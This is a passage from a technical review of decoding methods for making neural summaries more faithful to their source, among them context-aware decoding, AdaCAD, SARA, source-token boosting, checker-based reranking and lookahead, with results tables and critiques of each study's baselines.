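CPMI performed almost the same as beam search. This may be partly because Chae and colleagues used a much weaker penalty. They give $\lambda$ for BART as 0.0656 and attribute it to the CPMI paper, which prints 0.656. The domain-conditional version did better, but by less than one point. Some of that gain comes from the choice of phrase. "That is to say" scored highest of the 18 phrases they tried, apparently on the same articles as the main comparison. Without any phrase, the AlignScore was 60.48. But even the worst phrase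 reached 60.33, so a small gain over beam search seems real for BART.

The entropy threshold helped very little. Applying the domain-conditional penalty at every step gave an AlignScore of 60.57, 0.21 lower than applying it only at uncertain steps.

Chae and colleagues also checked by hand 500 summaries with an AlignScore of 0.5 or lower, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found errors in 232. In 120 of these, the keywords did not capture the topic. For a story about a football manager who wanted a new striker, the keywords were fragments of names, so nothing made the model less likely to add an unsupported "January" before "transfer window". Another 57 had wrong numbers, names or statistics. In the remaining 55, the keywords were suitable but the summary was still wrong.

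Their paper also includes a warning about AlignScore. A sentence picked at random from the article scored 97.64 on AlignScore but only 11.09 on ROUGE-L. Source contrast pushes a model towards the source's wording, so it could raise AlignScore simply by making the model copy more.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced the best-known version of source contrast, context-aware decoding (CAD). It multiplies the ordinary probability by the ratio of the two predictions, raised to a power $a$:

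$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x) \left( \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, x)}{p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})} \right)^{a}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into simple arithmetic on the logits:

$$\tilde{p} = \text{softmax}\left[(1 + a)\,\text{logits with source} - a\,\text{logits without source}\right]$$

At $a$ = 0, CAD is ordinary decoding. Unlike pure PMI, it always gives the prediction with the source more weight than the prediction without it. This protects against odd words that have a tiny probability even with the source, but a much smaller one without it. The same model makes both predictions, and the run without the source sees only the instruction ("Summarize the article in one sentence") and the summary so far.

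Suppose that two tokens compete at one step and $a$ = 0.5:

| | Logit with source | Logit without source | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported token | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 |
| Unsupported token | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.30 |

Ordinary decoding makes the unsupported token 1.22 times as probable as the supported one. After the adjustment, the supported token is 1.57 times as probable as the unsupported one. Any value of $a$ above about 0.15 would reverse the original order.

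Shi and colleagues tested eight models on XSum and CNN/DailyMail with $a$ = 0.5. They measured consistency mainly with FactKB, a classifier that judges whether a summary is faithful to its document. CAD raised LLaMA 30B's FactKB score from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum, and ROUGE-L rose too. FLAN-T5 11B, a model trained to follow instructions, gained less, rising from 90.4 to 93.1 on CNN/DailyMail and from 29.8 to 35.0 on XSum. When summarizing an XSum obituary of an actor called Lally, ordinary decoding gave him an unsupported first name and an age of 82, while CAD named two programmes he had appeared in.

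These effects are much larger than CPMI's, but the baseline was nucleus sampling with $p$ = 0.9, which usually does much worse than beam search. CAD may also have improved on sampling for a reason unrelated to the source. If the model gives every candidate the same probability without the source, the second term changes nothing and the formula multiplies the logits by 1.5. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67, and less random sampling tends to produce more consistent summaries. A fair test would compare CAD with sampling at a lower temperature, or remove the randomness altogether.

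Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the experiment with eight models, mostly newer ones, and again used sampling. With $a$ = 0.3, FactKB rose for all eight on XSum and for six on CNN/DailyMail. The two exceptions were the FLAN-T5 models, which dropped by about half a point. The averages over all eight models show how the strength of the contrast affects the result:

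| $a$ | CNN/DailyMail, FactKB | XSum, FactKB | PubMedQA, FactKB | PubMedQA, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.2 | 50.1 | 89.1 | 29.1 |
| 0.15 | 87.2 | 55.7 | 90.6 | 28.7 |
| 0.3 | 88.4 | 58.0 | 91.7 | 28.4 |
| 0.5 | 87.7 | 58.1 | 93.3 | 27.9 |

The task in PubMedQA is to answer a medical question from a research abstract, and Xu treats the answer as a query-focused summary. On this dataset, each increase in consistency came with some loss of overlap with the reference answer. On the news datasets, most of the benefit arrived by 0.3. The second run also made CAD slower than ordinary decoding, at 0.077 seconds per token compared with 0.042 on one graphics card.

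### Changing the strength from token to token

A fixed $a$ applies the same correction whether or not the model's memory disagrees with the source. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, set the strength separately at each step, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with the source ($P$) and without it ($Q$):

$$a_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log_2\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

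The value of $a_t$ is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 when the model has the source. If their probabilities without the source are 0.1 and 0.9, $a_t$ is 0.53. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, $a_t$ is 0.01.

For summaries, Wang and colleagues never let $a_t$ fall below 0.3, so AdaCAD is CAD with a strength that varies between 0.3 and 1. Without this minimum, the method would do almost nothing over the first few tokens, where the two predictions tend to agree, perhaps because summaries often have generic openings.

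They used greedy decoding throughout, so the temperature effect can't explain their results. They tested 500 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, along with TofuEval, which asks for summaries of interviews and meetings on a given topic. These are AlignScores for three of their five models:

| | Greedy | CAD | AdaCAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.44 | 91.01 | 94.97 | 85.49 |
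| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 88.22 | 88.52 | 88.68 | 83.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.80 | 90.61 | 93.05 | 83.97 |
| **XSum** | | | | |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.28 | 84.34 | 85.81 | 73.81 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 82.40 | 86.54 | 85.30 | 81.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.76 | 84.94 | 86.79 | 69.26 |
| **TofuEval** | | | | |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.66 | 83.93 | 85.07 | 75.24 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 78.56 | 79.86 | 81.16 | 77.54 |
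| Mistral 7B | 63.07 | 67.64 | 74.00 | 65.95 |

On news, CAD did slightly worse than greedy decoding for Llama 3 70B, although it helped Mistral 7B a lot. This supports the suspicion that much of CAD's original gain came from making sampling less random. AdaCAD did better than greedy decoding in all nine rows of the table, but by only 0.46 to 2.90 points for the instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. In a result not in the table, it lost 0.90 points on XSum with Llama 2 13B.

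On TofuEval, AdaCAD improved the base version of Llama 3 70B most on topics that were marginal to the conversation, raising its score from 61.19 to 75.79. On main topics, the score rose from 81.64 to 88.06. A model may be more likely to invent material when asked about something the transcript barely mentions, which would leave more errors for source contrast to correct. The instruction-tuned version gained about the same on both, 2.6 points on main topics and 2.5 on marginal ones.

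COIECD, the last column, comes from Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*. It sorts tokens into two groups. For each token, it calculates the surprise, −log $p$, given the source, and subtracts the entropy of the prediction made without the source. Natural text tends to stay within a narrow band of this difference, so COIECD treats a token outside the band as a sign of conflict between the source and the model's memory. Conflicting tokens get the CAD score. Other tokens get

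$$\log p_{\text{without}} + a\,(\log p_{\text{with}} - \log p_{\text{without}})$$

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on question answering with $a$ = 1, where this second formula reduces to the ordinary prediction with the source. Wang and colleagues followed earlier practice for summaries and set $a$ = 0.5, which gives equal weight to the predictions with and without the article. Without the source, a model answering a question still has the question and may know the answer, but a model writing a summary has only the instruction to summarize. This probably explains why COIECD scored below greedy decoding on news for every model except Mistral 7B.

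Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that these methods belong to one family:

$$q(y_t) \propto p_{\text{without}}(y_t)^{1-\tau}\; p_{\text{with}}(y_t)^{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is a weight, not CPMI's threshold. The formula gives ordinary decoding when $\tau = 1$. CAD uses $\tau = 1 + a$, AdaCAD uses $\tau = 1 + a_t$, and COIECD switches between $a$ and $1 + a$. The result lies between the predictions with and without the source when $\tau$ is below 1, and goes beyond the prediction with the source when $\tau$ is above 1, by an amount that grows without limit as $\tau$ increases.

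The overshoot can distort length, because the model also ends a summary by choosing a token. If the source makes another word more likely relative to stopping, CAD exaggerates that difference and the summary runs too long. If the source makes stopping more likely, the summary may end too early. In an example from Wang and colleagues, CAD was supposed to summarize a council's decision about a budget report. It copied a line of the meeting transcript and then continued the dialogue, adding a speaker who introduced himself as the city manager.

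Jiang and colleagues focus mainly on a different danger, that a wrong passage can override a model's correct knowledge. They test models on factual questions, where such an override counts as a failure. A factually consistent summary, however, should follow its source even when the source is wrong.

### Learning the weights

SARA, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, developed for summarization, adds a third prediction. Besides the whole article and the bare instruction, the model reads a shortened article made of key sentences, which a separate extraction model selects. At each step, SARA combines the logits as follows:

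$$(1 + a_t)\left[b_t\,\text{logits}_{\text{article}} + c_t\,\text{logits}_{\text{key sentences}}\right] - a_t\,\text{logits}_{\text{instruction only}}$$

The weights all lie between 0 and 1, and $b_t + c_t = 1$. A small neural network sets them from the language model's internal states, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that adds three ROUGE scores to a FactKB score. These are the results with the chat version of Llama 2 7B:

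| | Ordinary decoding | CAD | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, FactKB | 91.34 | 93.14 | 93.95 |
| CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | 33.63 | 34.02 | 34.57 |
| WikiHow, FactKB | 83.59 | 84.84 | 85.52 |
| WikiHow, ROUGE-L | 23.18 | 22.91 | 23.19 |
| NYT50, FactKB | 85.31 | 88.05 | 89.46 |
| NYT50, ROUGE-L | 31.36 | 33.33 | 33.50 |

WikiHow contains instructional articles, and NYT50 contains *New York Times* articles with summaries of at least 50 words. On WikiHow, CAD improved consistency but slightly lowered ROUGE-L, which Liu and colleagues attribute to too much emphasis on the source. SARA's ROUGE-L matched that of ordinary decoding.

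The FactKB scores overstate SARA's advantage, since its training rewarded high FactKB scores. An ablation with GPT-Neo, an older model with about 3 billion parameters, gives an idea of how much. On CNN/DailyMail, CAD scored 83.60 and SARA 85.17. Without FactKB in the reward, SARA scored 84.60, so over a third of its lead over CAD depended on including FactKB in the reward.

Learning a weight for every token also seems to add little. Fixed weights of 0.5 for all three predictions scored 84.60, the same as the learned weights without the FactKB reward. When Liu and colleagues removed the key sentences but kept the learned weights, the score fell to 82.73, below plain CAD. Most of SARA's remaining advantage therefore appears to come from showing the model a shorter article.

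GPT-4 also ranked the summaries written with GPT-Neo. On CNN/DailyMail, it put SARA first for faithfulness in 60% of cases, compared with 31% for CAD and 9% for ordinary decoding. The reward did not use GPT-4, so this is better evidence that SARA improves on CAD, at least for a weak model.

### Raising the scores of words in the source

Context-Fidelity Boosting, from Zhang and colleagues, raises the logit of every token that appears in the source and no others. The simplest version adds a fixed bonus and doesn't use a prediction made without the source. The second compares the predictions made with and without the source once, at the start, and adds a larger bonus the more they differ. The third gives larger bonuses to source tokens that the model is attending to and to tokens whose meaning is close to that of the source as a whole.

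For the climber's story, "eleven" and "wrist" would get a bonus and "Africa's" would not. However, a legitimate paraphrase such as "woman" would not get one either, so the method discourages rewording along with invention. These are the FactKB scores on summaries, with every method using nucleus sampling and all three models tuned to follow instructions or chat:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
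|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | |
| CAD | 96.39 | 97.26 | 94.57 |
| AdaCAD | 85.67 | 89.97 | 87.67 |
| COIECD | 75.08 | 80.19 | 83.46 |
| Fixed bonus | 95.37 | 98.85 | 95.15 |
| Bonus scaled by divergence | 95.93 | 98.69 | 97.23 |
| Bonus varied by token | 96.87 | 97.24 | 94.31 |
| **XSum** | | | |
| CAD | 39.22 | 26.91 | 45.77 |
| AdaCAD | 29.19 | 38.83 | 42.81 |
| COIECD | 27.09 | 9.51 | 51.90 |
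| Fixed bonus | 54.25 | 54.38 | 66.33 |
| Bonus scaled by divergence | 56.02 | 55.02 | 66.85 |
| Bonus varied by token | 48.69 | 37.91 | 55.29 |

Boosting clearly beats CAD on XSum, but the table has no row for plain decoding, so it can't show whether any of the methods improved on it. Xu's experiment provides a rough baseline, with ordinary sampling from an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B scoring 55.7 on XSum, about the same as the best boosted score for Mistral in the table. The prompts and model versions may differ, so this doesn't prove that boosting failed, but a method could beat CAD by a large margin and still be no better than plain decoding.

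AdaCAD's results in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are also hard to reconcile with those in its own paper. Wang and colleagues found it at least as consistent as CAD on CNN/DailyMail for all five of their models, with ROUGE-L scores within about a point of each other. In the later comparison by Zhang and colleagues, AdaCAD scored 7 to 11 points lower than CAD on FactKB, and its ROUGE-L score for Llama 3 8B was 21.80, compared with 35.92 for CAD. The consistency metrics differ, and sampling may put AdaCAD at a disadvantage because its weaker contrast leaves more randomness in the output. But such a large gap in ROUGE-L suggests a problem with the settings or the implementation.

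The human ratings in the same paper add to the doubt. Three annotators rated outputs for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and 100 questions. For faithfulness, AdaCAD averaged 4.03 out of 5, CAD averaged 3.82, and boosting with a bonus that varies by token averaged 4.31. Fluency ratings were similar for all three methods. These averages combine summaries with answers to questions, so they don't show how the methods compare on summaries alone.

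The three versions of boosting are easier to compare, because the same code and settings presumably produced all of them. Scaling the bonus by the divergence changed FactKB by between −0.16 and +2.08 points compared with a fixed bonus. In this experiment, then, nearly all of the gain came from simply favoring words from the source, and comparing predictions with and without the source added little.

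### How the gains compare with those of beam search

Only van der Poel et al. and Chae et al. compared source contrast with beam search on summaries. Both used XSum and found small effects.

| Method | Main comparison |
|---|---|
| CPMI | Beam search |
| Domain-conditional PMI | Beam search |
| CAD | Nucleus sampling |
| AdaCAD | Greedy decoding |
| COIECD | Greedy decoding, on question answering |
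| SARA | Ordinary decoding and CAD, without beam search |
| Context-Fidelity Boosting | CAD, AdaCAD and COIECD, all with nucleus sampling |

AdaCAD's results allow an indirect comparison with beam search, because Ye and colleagues measured beam search against greedy decoding with the same metric. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B, AdaCAD scored 0.46 points higher than greedy decoding on CNN/DailyMail and 2.90 points higher on XSum. In their study, beam search scored 0.7 to 2.5 points higher than greedy decoding for the two instructed models. The gains are close and the studies used different models and articles, so these results give no reason to think AdaCAD would beat beam search.

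For some base models, AdaCAD's gains are far larger than any from beam search. It raised Mistral 7B's score on XSum by 28 points, while beam search's largest lead was 9.2. However, Mistral's greedy score of 58.76 was far below the Llama models' scores, so the model may often have failed to write a proper summary. If so, source contrast could have helped by keeping the model on the task rather than by correcting individual facts.

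CPMI already changes the scores inside a beam search, and a beam search could use CAD's adjusted probabilities just as easily. None of the studies of CAD and its later variants tested the method with beam search on summaries.

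## Scoring completed drafts with a separate checker

The simplest way to add a check is reranking, because beam search already produces several finished summaries. The summarizer runs an ordinary beam search and keeps all *k* finished drafts. An external checker then scores each draft against the source, and the system returns the draft with the best score instead of the most probable one.

A separate model checks the summarizer's completed drafts, so this method is not self-verification. It is still a benchmark for self-verification, because the separate model may catch errors that the summarizer would miss. The method also provides its own comparison with beam search, since the baseline is the draft that ranked first before the check.

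### An early failure

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, reranked news summaries with entailment models. For a draft with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a source document $D$, the score was

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j)$$

where $N(d, s_j)$ is the probability that source sentence $d$ entails summary sentence $s_j$. The formula takes the maximum over the source because one supporting sentence is enough, and the average over the summary because every sentence needs support. It can miss support that is spread over two source sentences. "A climber from Leeds raised £4,000" is an example, because the climber's home town is in one sentence of the article and the sum is in the next.

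They first tried five entailment models on 107 CNN/DailyMail articles for which crowd workers had found both correct and incorrect summaries among five drafts. The summarizer's top-ranked draft was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking the drafts with BERT, the strongest of the five models, reduced this to 28.0%. InferSent and ESIM reduced it to 38.3% and 39.3%, and the other two models increased it.

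The final test covered 100 new articles and used ESIM because the BERT model was not available at the time. After reranking, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. A difference this small could be due to chance, but it shows no sign of improvement. The task was also harder than before, since ESIM chose among 100 drafts per article instead of five, which made it more likely that at least one incorrect draft would be overrated.

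Falke and colleagues suggest that the entailment models failed because they were trained on text unlike news and because such models often rely on shortcuts, such as counting shared words. One article reported that a home built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. A draft summary wrongly stated that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Nearly every word comes from the article, and all five models gave the sentence at least a 96% probability of being entailed. Only BERT gave a higher score to a correct alternative.

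### Why one metric is not enough

Wan and colleagues returned to reranking with checkers designed for summaries. They found that a reranker overfits when it uses only one checker, because it selects drafts that the checker overrates. Choosing XSum drafts by FactCC barely changed the DAE error rate. Choosing them by DAE raised FactCC only from 22.97 to 23.27 and QuestEval from 37.05 to 37.28.

Their answer was a composite score. They fitted a linear regression to a large collection of human judgements of faithfulness, which gave these weights:

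$$\text{composite} = 0.29\,\text{FactCC} - 0.29\,\text{DAE} + 1.97\,\text{BS-Fact} + 0.94\,\text{QuestEval} - 1.91$$

DAE has a negative weight because it is an error rate. All four metrics run from 0 to 1 here. BS-Fact doesn't dominate the choice despite having by far the largest weight, because its scores are close together. Raising a draft's FactCC score from 0 to 1 adds 0.29 to its combined score. The same gain would require a BS-Fact increase of 0.15, but on XSum the best BS-Fact score in the beam was on average only 0.007 above that of the returned summary.

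The composite agreed with human judgement better than any of its parts did. Its linear correlation on a separate set of rated summaries was 0.37, compared with 0.30 for BS-Fact, the best single metric. On XSum alone it was 0.31, compared with 0.20, which is still weak.

Ye and colleagues, who also consider single metrics unreliable, combine metrics without weights when they build training data. They compare two summaries with two metrics and discard the pair if the metrics rank the summaries differently. A reranker can't use this rule unchanged, because it has to return a summary for every article.

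### Lookahead

Reranking can only choose among the drafts that beam search happens to finish. Lookahead, the second method that Wan and colleagues tested, brings the checker into the search. Before committing to a token, the decoder provisionally completes the summary from that token and scores the completed draft. Each candidate token $y_t$ then gets the score

$$f(y_t) = \log P(y_{1:t} \mid x) + w \cdot \max_{\hat{y} \in L(y_{1:t})} h(\hat{y}, x)$$

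The first term is the usual beam-search score of the prefix. $L(y_{1:t})$ is the set of completed drafts that begin with that prefix, $h$ is the consistency score of a draft, and $w$ is the weight on that score. In the main experiments, $h$ was BS-Fact and $L$ contained a single draft, completed by greedy decoding. To save time, the decoder examined only the five most probable tokens at each step. The weight was 25 for CNN/DailyMail and 55 for XSum.

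Take the earlier example, in which the model can continue "A woman from Leeds has climbed Kilimanjaro," with "Africa's" (probability 0.40) or "eleven" (0.30). With invented consistency scores and $w$ = 55, the choice works out like this:

| | "Africa's" | "eleven" |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the token | −0.92 | −1.20 |
| Provisional ending | Africa's highest mountain. | eleven days after breaking her wrist. |
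| Consistency score of the completed draft | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Total | −0.92 + 55 × 0.88 = 47.48 | −1.20 + 55 × 0.91 = 48.85 |

The table leaves out the log probability of the earlier words because it is the same for both candidates. Greedy decoding would choose "Africa's", but lookahead chooses "eleven". The decoder then discards both endings, adds "eleven" to the summary and repeats the process for the next token. With this weight, a lead of just over 0.005 in the consistency score is enough to outweigh the higher probability the model gives "Africa's", so the check has a strong influence even though BS-Fact scores differ so little.

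### Results against beam search

These are the results for BART with a beam size of ten. The last column shows the results of using lookahead during the search and then reranking the finished drafts with the composite score.

| | Beam search | Reranking | Lookahead | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XSum** | | | | |
| Free of factual errors (human raters) | 43.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% | not rated |
| FactCC | 22.97 | 40.11 | 23.38 | 38.86 |
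| DAE error rate | 63.49 | 51.48 | 50.04 | 41.04 |
| QuestEval | 37.05 | 40.10 | 39.24 | 41.94 |
| BS-Fact | 89.45 | 89.79 | 90.78 | 90.78 |
| ROUGE-L | 37.11 | 36.42 | 35.27 | 34.71 |
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | |
| Free of factual errors (human raters) | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | not rated |
| FactCC | 84.23 | 90.27 | 86.10 | 91.68 |
| DAE error rate | 3.30 | 1.92 | 1.68 | 1.08 |
| QuestEval | 60.03 | 62.57 | 61.80 | 63.69 |
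| BS-Fact | 94.20 | 94.31 | 95.32 | 95.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 29.99 | 30.08 | 28.66 | 28.86 |

The human ratings matter most, because the reranker's composite score contains all four automatic metrics and lookahead uses one of them. On XSum, raters found 87 of 200 beam-search summaries free of errors, compared with 99 after reranking and 113 with lookahead. The gain from lookahead is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gain from reranking could be. Raters found major errors in 44.5% of summaries with beam search, 36.5% with reranking and 31.5% with lookahead.

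On CNN/DailyMail, each method produced one more error-free summary out of 200 than beam search did. Because 98% of beam search's summaries were already error-free, this result is weak evidence of how well the methods work on text where beam search makes more errors.

FactCC scores are misleading for comparing reranking and lookahead on XSum. Reranking raised the score by 17 points, but it uses FactCC to select drafts. Lookahead raised it by less than half a point, though human raters preferred lookahead. DAE and QuestEval are fairer tests of lookahead, which uses neither, and its scores on both metrics improved on both datasets.

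Part of lookahead's advantage comes from acting before a draft is complete. When Wan and colleagues reranked XSum drafts by BS-Fact alone, the DAE error rate was 56.33. Lookahead with the same metric lowered it to 50.04, presumably by reaching summaries that ordinary beam search had dropped. On XSum, greedy decoding with lookahead did slightly better than a plain beam of ten on all four automatic metrics, with a DAE error rate of 60.46. On CNN/DailyMail, it did much worse than beam search on FactCC and DAE.

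Lookahead lowered ROUGE-L by 1.84 points on XSum and 1.33 on CNN/DailyMail, while reranking changed it less. Some of the loss on XSum may be harmless, since a summary that leaves out an unsupported detail loses overlap with a reference that includes it. Lookahead's summaries also copied more from the source, although human readers found them the most informative.

### What the extra drafts cost in time

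Reranking adds little time to beam search if the checker is fast. On XSum, Wan and colleagues measured 0.39 seconds per summary for greedy decoding, 0.77 for reranking and 3.00 for lookahead. They do not report a per-summary time for plain beam search, but their total run times imply that it takes about twice as long as greedy decoding, which would account for nearly all of the 0.77 seconds. The scores printed beside the 0.77 figure match those of reranking by BS-Fact alone, so reranking by the full composite would probably take longer.

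The figure for lookahead may be too low for the main experiment. Elsewhere in the paper, lookahead takes 33 hours on XSum and about 70 on CNN/DailyMail, roughly 8 to 17 times as long as beam search, which takes 4. To avoid this slowdown, the researchers also trained a model to imitate the improved summaries with greedy decoding.

A later experiment found a much larger slowdown. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) applied lookahead to an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They used a small entailment model as the checker and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck to grade the finished summaries. The consistency score is the average percentage of a summary's sentences that the source supports.

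| | XSum, consistency | XSum, seconds | CNN/DailyMail, consistency | CNN/DailyMail, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, ordinary decoding | 66.7 | 1.74 | 71.7 | 1.93 |
| Llama 1B, CAD | 70.1 | 13.3 | 75.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 1B, lookahead | 70.9 | 114.1 | 75.9 | 158.9 |
| Llama 3B, ordinary decoding | 76.2 | 3.10 | 80.1 | 4.46 |

Lookahead improved consistency by 4.2 points on both datasets but took 66 to 82 times as long. The 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary decoding was more consistent and far faster, so it is the better choice for anyone with enough memory to run it.

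CAD needs no separate checker, yet it scored within a point of lookahead in about an eighth of the time. The differences in score are about the size of the standard errors. CAD's times look high, since Xu found that it took less than twice as long as ordinary decoding, so a better implementation might speed up both methods. But lookahead would still have to write a whole draft for every candidate token.

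### Giving the reranker better drafts

In *Improving Consistency for Text Summarization with Energy Functions*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues used diverse beam search because the drafts from one regular beam search are so alike. They trained a scorer alongside BART to rate whole summaries. On a question-answering measure of faithfulness, their system beat plain BART by about 1 point on XSum and 24 on CNN/DailyMail. The training also changed the summarizer, so these gains can't all be credited to reranking. The researchers also report that search methods with more varied drafts generally perform worse than regular beam search, so a reranker that uses them has to offset that loss.

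A newer experiment shows the same drawback. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) generated 16 drafts per article with diverse beam search and reranked them with FENICE, a metric that splits a summary into small facts and checks them against the source. They graded the results with FIZZ, a separate but similar metric. Averaged over BART, PEGASUS and T5, the FIZZ score on XSum rose from 25.05 to 33.23, but ROUGE-L fell from 34.64 to 30.04. On CNN/DailyMail, FIZZ rose by less than half a point.

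Reranking drafts by a combination of FENICE and a score for agreement among drafts made little difference to human ratings. On 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, raters gave the selected summaries 4.87 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 4.79 for summaries without reranking. Using FIZZ in place of FENICE gave 4.77. As in the earlier experiment, the CNN/DailyMail summaries contained few errors for raters to find.

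Choosing among whole drafts also can't remove every error if one draft has the wrong sum and another has the wrong town. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, therefore split the drafts into sentences and build a new summary from the best ones. Their program scores each sentence for relevance and factual support, penalizes repetition between sentences, and selects a fixed number of them. It then puts the chosen sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble.

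Rebuilding the summaries this way raised BART's AlignScore on CNN/DailyMail from 91.55 to 94.63 but lowered its ROUGE-L from 30.68 to 26.23. For Llama 3 8B, AlignScore rose from 75.08 to 79.56 and ROUGE-L fell from 24.20 to 16.39. In a blind comparison on 100 articles, half with each model, annotators rated the rebuilt summaries 4.47 out of 5 for consistency and the direct ones 4.03. They found the rebuilt summaries slightly less coherent, unsurprisingly, since the sentences come from different drafts. Only one person judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues warn that the gains in automatic scores may partly reflect similarity between the metrics used to select the sentences and those used to grade them.

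### Guiding beam search by entailment

Another response to the failure of entailment reranking was to apply the entailment model earlier, while the search could still change course. Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, did this with a smaller version of BART and a beam of five. For each partial summary in the beam, their decoder takes the ten most probable next tokens and completes a draft from each. An entailment model then estimates the probability that the source entails the draft, and the decoder mixes this with the probability of the token:

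$$P_{\text{weighted}} = (1 - \alpha)\,P_{\text{token}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{entail}}$$

The decoder adds the result to the running score of the partial summary and keeps the best five. The experiments used $\alpha$ = 0.8, which gives most of the weight to the entailment model. (The paper's pseudocode attaches $\alpha$ to the other term, but its examples fit the equation.) In one example, ordinary beam search ($\alpha$ = 0) produced five drafts that all included the false claim that the tennis player Venus Williams had died in a car crash. The article was about a crash that killed a 78-year-old man. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, none of the drafts included the claim.

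When the drafts were completed, or rolled out, greedy decoding tended to finish them with similar words however they began, so the entailment model had little basis for telling them apart. Sridhar and Visser therefore changed what the summarizer attends to during a rollout. They compare each source word with the words already in the partial summary and call the closely related ones salient. One version makes the model ignore source words below a salience threshold, which encourages copying. The other keeps every word but adjusts its weight, which suits summaries that need more rewording. The check begins only once the partial summary reaches a minimum length.

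Four annotators rated 50 summaries, drawn equally from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The new method averaged 3.48 and beam search 3.37. The paper reports that the new method was significantly better than two other ways of reducing hallucination, but does not report a significant improvement over beam search. A gap of 0.11 on 50 summaries is weak evidence that the new method improves on beam search.

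On 820 articles per dataset, the automatic scores were mixed on XSum, but all four fell on CNN/DailyMail. One version of SummaC rose from −0.358 to −0.279 on XSum and fell from 0.137 to 0.032 on CNN/DailyMail. Sridhar and Visser argue that the metrics are unreliable and favour copied text. They may be right, but their human ratings combine the two datasets, so the ratings can't show whether the method helped on CNN/DailyMail.

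They also measured whether the check led the search to more varied text. For $n$ drafts, with $b_i$ as the set of different words in draft $i$, their measure is

$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{n-2} \left| (b_i \cup b_{i+1}) \setminus (b_i \cap b_{i+1}) \right|}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

The numerator of the diversity score counts the words that appear in only one of two neighbouring drafts. Five drafts have four neighbouring pairs, but the denominator counts all ten possible pairs, so the score is 0.4 times the average difference between neighbours. On XSum, the score rose from 2.27 with beam search to about 2.5, or from 5.7 differing words per neighbouring pair to 6.3. On CNN/DailyMail, it fell from 1.75 to about 1.0. The researchers say that summaries that mostly copy the source need less reranking. This would explain a small effect, but not why the drafts became more alike than with beam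 search.

To save time, the decoder can run the check less often. On XSum, checking every two, four or eight tokens gave the same scores to four decimal places. Sridhar and Visser take this to mean that longer intervals are safe. It could also mean that the check rarely changed the output in those runs.

### When the provisional ending is wrong

All lookahead methods judge a prefix by words that the final summary may not contain. Harary and colleagues object that a low score doesn't show whether the prefix is already inconsistent with the source or the error is only in the provisional ending. In the second case, the decoder penalizes a prefix that could still have led to a faithful summary.

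Suppose the summary of the climber's story begins "A climber from Leeds" and the next word could be "reached" or "raised". The model drafts "reached the top of Africa's highest mountain" and "raised £4,000 for a children's hospice". The checker marks down the first draft, so the decoder may choose "raised". But "reached" was a sound choice, because the summary could have continued with "the summit of Mount Kilimanjaro". The mistake doesn't make the summary inconsistent, but the summary now opens with the fundraising and may never mention the climb.

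The penalty is partly justified, because the provisional ending is what the model would write without intervention, so a bad one is a real warning. The penalty also does no harm if every candidate leads to the same bad ending, since all their scores fall by the same amount. But the decoder will check again before it writes "Africa's" and could avoid the phrase then, which would make it unnecessary to penalize "reached" several words earlier.

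The lookahead formula takes a maximum, so it can score several endings for each prefix and keep the best score, which should make this kind of mistake rarer. Wan and colleagues tested this by adding lookahead to greedy decoding and completing each prefix with a beam search instead of a single greedy draft. The DAE error rate fell from 6.42 to 5.33 on CNN/DailyMail but rose from 60.46 to 61.90 on XSum. They suspect that the search may find a good ending that the greedy decoder then doesn't follow.

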